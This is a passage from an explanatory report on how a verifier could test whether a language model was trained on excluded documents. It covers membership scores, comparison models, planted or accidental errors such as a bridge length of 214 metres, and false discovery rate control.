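A verifier with the declared data could train a comparison model on it and ask both models the same questions. If only the developer's model gave the correct load limit, the declared data would probably not be the source. This test would be expensive for a large model, and it can reveal only undeclared rewrites, because both models would learn from a rewrite in the declared data.

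### Many facts tested together

Testing more facts seems to quickly make up for a high false alarm rate. At the 40% rate, one correct answer multiplies the odds of exposure by 2.25 (90% ÷ 40%). If ten such facts were independent, ten correct answers would multiply the odds by about 3,300 and raise a 5% prior above 99%.

Facts from one report are not independent, though. A model trained on a good history of the railway might give the bridge's date, length, engineer and load limit without having seen the report. If one book contained all ten facts, ten correct answers would be little more evidence that the model had seen the report than one. The verifier should therefore choose facts that rarely occur together elsewhere.

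Another solution is to compare the excluded text with similar texts that the model has not seen. With the twin as the reference, 13 pairs of inserted and unseen documents were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. By the same calculation, about 20 pairs would be enough for a false alarm rate of 1%. With the earlier checkpoint as the reference, the verifier would need 87 pairs even at the 5% rate.

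If the prior probability of exposure is 5%, a positive result from the 13 pairs raises it to only 46%, while one from 20 pairs at the stricter false alarm rate raises it to 81%. These numbers come from membership scores on the documents themselves. A test on rewrites would probably need more pairs, because exposure to a rewrite changes the original's score less than exposure to the original does.

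Good pairs are also hard to find. The researchers chose by coin flip which document to insert, but a verifier has to find unseen reports that are as similar as possible to the excluded ones. If the model was trained more heavily on the subject of the excluded reports, it will do better on all of them, and adding more reports will not remove the bias. Unpublished reports from the same institution might be the best available match.

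Statistical corrections can limit false accusations when a verifier tests many texts at once. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can be added to existing tests and guarantees a limit on the expected share of accusations that are wrong. Such guarantees don't make a weak test better at detecting texts the model has seen. When the OLMo 2 researchers applied a 5% limit to their comparison with the twin, the basic test identified no inserted documents, even in a pool where half of the documents were inserted. An improved version that allowed for the noise in each document's score identified about 54 of 4,832.

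### Errors peculiar to the source

Some published texts accidentally contain something close to a planted fact. Suppose the Arven report gives the bridge's length as 214 metres because of a typing error, while every other source gives the correct 241. A model that answers 214 was probably trained on the report or on something derived from it. General knowledge of the subject would have led it to 241, so false alarms should be rare. A correct but unusual measurement that nobody else published could serve the same purpose.

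The verifier can't calculate this rate as exactly as for a planted fact, because nobody chose the error at random. A model that has not reliably learned the length might produce 214 by swapping digits itself. That explanation would be less likely if the model also reproduced several unrelated errors, or if models not exposed to the text did not give the same wrong answers.

The method is likely to miss many rewrites. A language model that rewrites the report may correct the length, and a model trained on several sources may output the figure that most of them give. An error can also spread legitimately. If a newspaper copied 214 metres from the report, a model could have learned it from the newspaper, which would break the promise only if the promise covers articles based on the report.

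If the developer has declared its data, the verifier can settle some of these cases by searching it for the error. Few texts will contain both "Arven" and "214", so the verifier can read all of them and look for other details from the report. This search can find a paraphrase or translation that shares no long run of words with the original, as long as the rewrite kept the error.
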